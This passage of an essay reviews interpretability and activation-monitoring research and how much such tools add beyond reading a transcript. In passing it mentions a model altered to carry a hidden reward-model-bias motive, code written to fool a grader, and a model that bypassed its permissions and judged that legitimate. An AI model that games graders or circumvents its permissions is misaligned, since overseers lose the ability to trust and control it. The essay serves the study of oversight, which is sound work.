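To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers wrote biographies of invented people, with invented countries, foods and games, and trained only the target model on them. Neither method named a single attribute correctly from the target's activations. When the researchers instead trained only the describing model on such biographies, LIT gave the answer in the biography 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target model had never encountered the invented values, so they must have come from the describing model.

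These experiments used small models and didn't include NLAs. An NLA's describing model starts as a copy of the target, so the two have much the same knowledge, which makes it harder to tell which model's knowledge a description contains. In the Haiku audit, the describing model was a copy of the altered Haiku, which had already been trained on the Oxford documents. The NLA may have mentioned reward-model bias because the altered Haiku represented it while writing the recipe, or because the describing model associated chocolate with the Oxford study. Either would help an auditor find the planted motive, but only the first would show what the altered Haiku represented as it wrote. A useful control would give the same NLA activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe. If the NLA still mentioned the bias, the describing model would be the likely source.

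How much a description adds also depends on who is reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was more accurate with an NLA's descriptions of its activations than with the text, but Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. Comparing a tool with a weak transcript reader can therefore make the tool look more useful than it would be to an investigator who has a strong reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably also score highly on the tests they used to track their NLAs' progress.

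### How much the original activations matter

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (October 2026) asked the narrower question of whether a monitor that learns to predict behaviour from activations needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour.

Four Qwen and Gemma models were given stories from people asking whether they had been in the wrong, and a hint about which answer the user expected. When a model gave the hinted answer, a monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the conversation ended, and it could use the activations from the whole conversation.

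For comparison, the researchers trained other monitors on altered versions of the same conversations. One version paraphrased the user's message. Another kept the exact words but put the whole conversation into a single message, and a third added a system prompt saying that this was a replay. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run:

| Activations available to the monitor | AUROC across the four models |
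|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words in a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased message | 0.87–0.91 |

The original activations gave a consistent but small advantage, at most 0.014 over the best alternative in any setting. The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing the message changed whether the hint affected the answer. In these cases, the model may have been close to choosing either answer, which would make small differences in the computation matter more.

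This result is compatible with the one from CHIVE because the tasks differed. Oldfield and colleagues trained each monitor on many examples of one question with two possible answers, whereas the CHIVE predictors had to interpret the output of general-purpose tools for thousands of different edits. Every monitor in the table used activations from the same model, even for the altered versions, so the study doesn't measure what activations add to a transcript. It does show that monitors can predict accurately from activations without relying on traces unique to the original run.

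### The case for the tools

Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the CHIVE paper, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, calls the comparison a fair test in a comment on the paper's forum version. It isn't always obvious which part of a prompt matters. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave its popularity as a reason. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. A tool could have drawn attention to the show's position. Marks became less confident in the tools because they didn't improve predictions overall.

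Marks still expects activation readings to be more useful where nobody can run a clean experiment on the input. One example is evaluation awareness, since it would be very hard to build a realistic test in which a model could kill someone. Another is an answer whose flaw is too subtle for people to notice, but which the model represents as wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues offer two further defences. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and unusual choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent its plan more clearly, which would make the plan easier to read. Investigators also often want to know about the model's state, such as whether it knew that its code concealed misbehaviour. The transcript may show that anyone could have known this without showing that the model did.

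The first defence is plausible but untested, and failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes gives little reason to expect success on harder ones. On the second, the researchers agree that detecting a state can be valuable in itself, but reply that claims about states often imply something about what the model would have done in a different state. One of Anthropic's system cards says that a model that had got around its permissions "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which a reading of its view doesn't establish. The reading may also come from a point after the action, as with the references to deception in the case of the tool that returned 492.

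Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. That seems like the right standard for the tools they tested. It doesn't apply to claims that only describe a model's internal state, without implying what the model would otherwise have done, but those claims still need evidence that the reading is accurate.

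### What a report should disclose

Most case studies in Anthropic's system cards omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues point out that without this comparison, nobody can tell how much the activations contributed. They suggest separating what is visible in the transcript from what was found only with the tool. A reading that agrees with the transcript can still be useful, but a report should present it as confirmation, not as a discovery.

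Before taking any readings, the investigator can give the full transcript to a capable model or a colleague, ask for several explanations with probabilities, and save the answer. This order makes the comparison fairest, because someone who has already seen the readings will find it hard to judge what the transcript alone would have suggested.

The report should identify the layer and tokens, explain how the investigator chose them, and say how many readings were uninformative or suggested a different cause. It should say which readings came before the action and which came after. If a language model wrote the descriptions, the report should also say what that model was trained on, particularly if it could have learned about the suspected cause. The report should state what the explanation predicts and whether anyone tested the prediction.

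For Claude's bedtime remarks, an investigator might report that the transcript reader gave "Claude thinks it is late" a probability of 20 per cent, and that activation readings taken before the remark raised this to 60 per cent. The investigator would then report how often Claude made the remark in new samples after being told the correct time.
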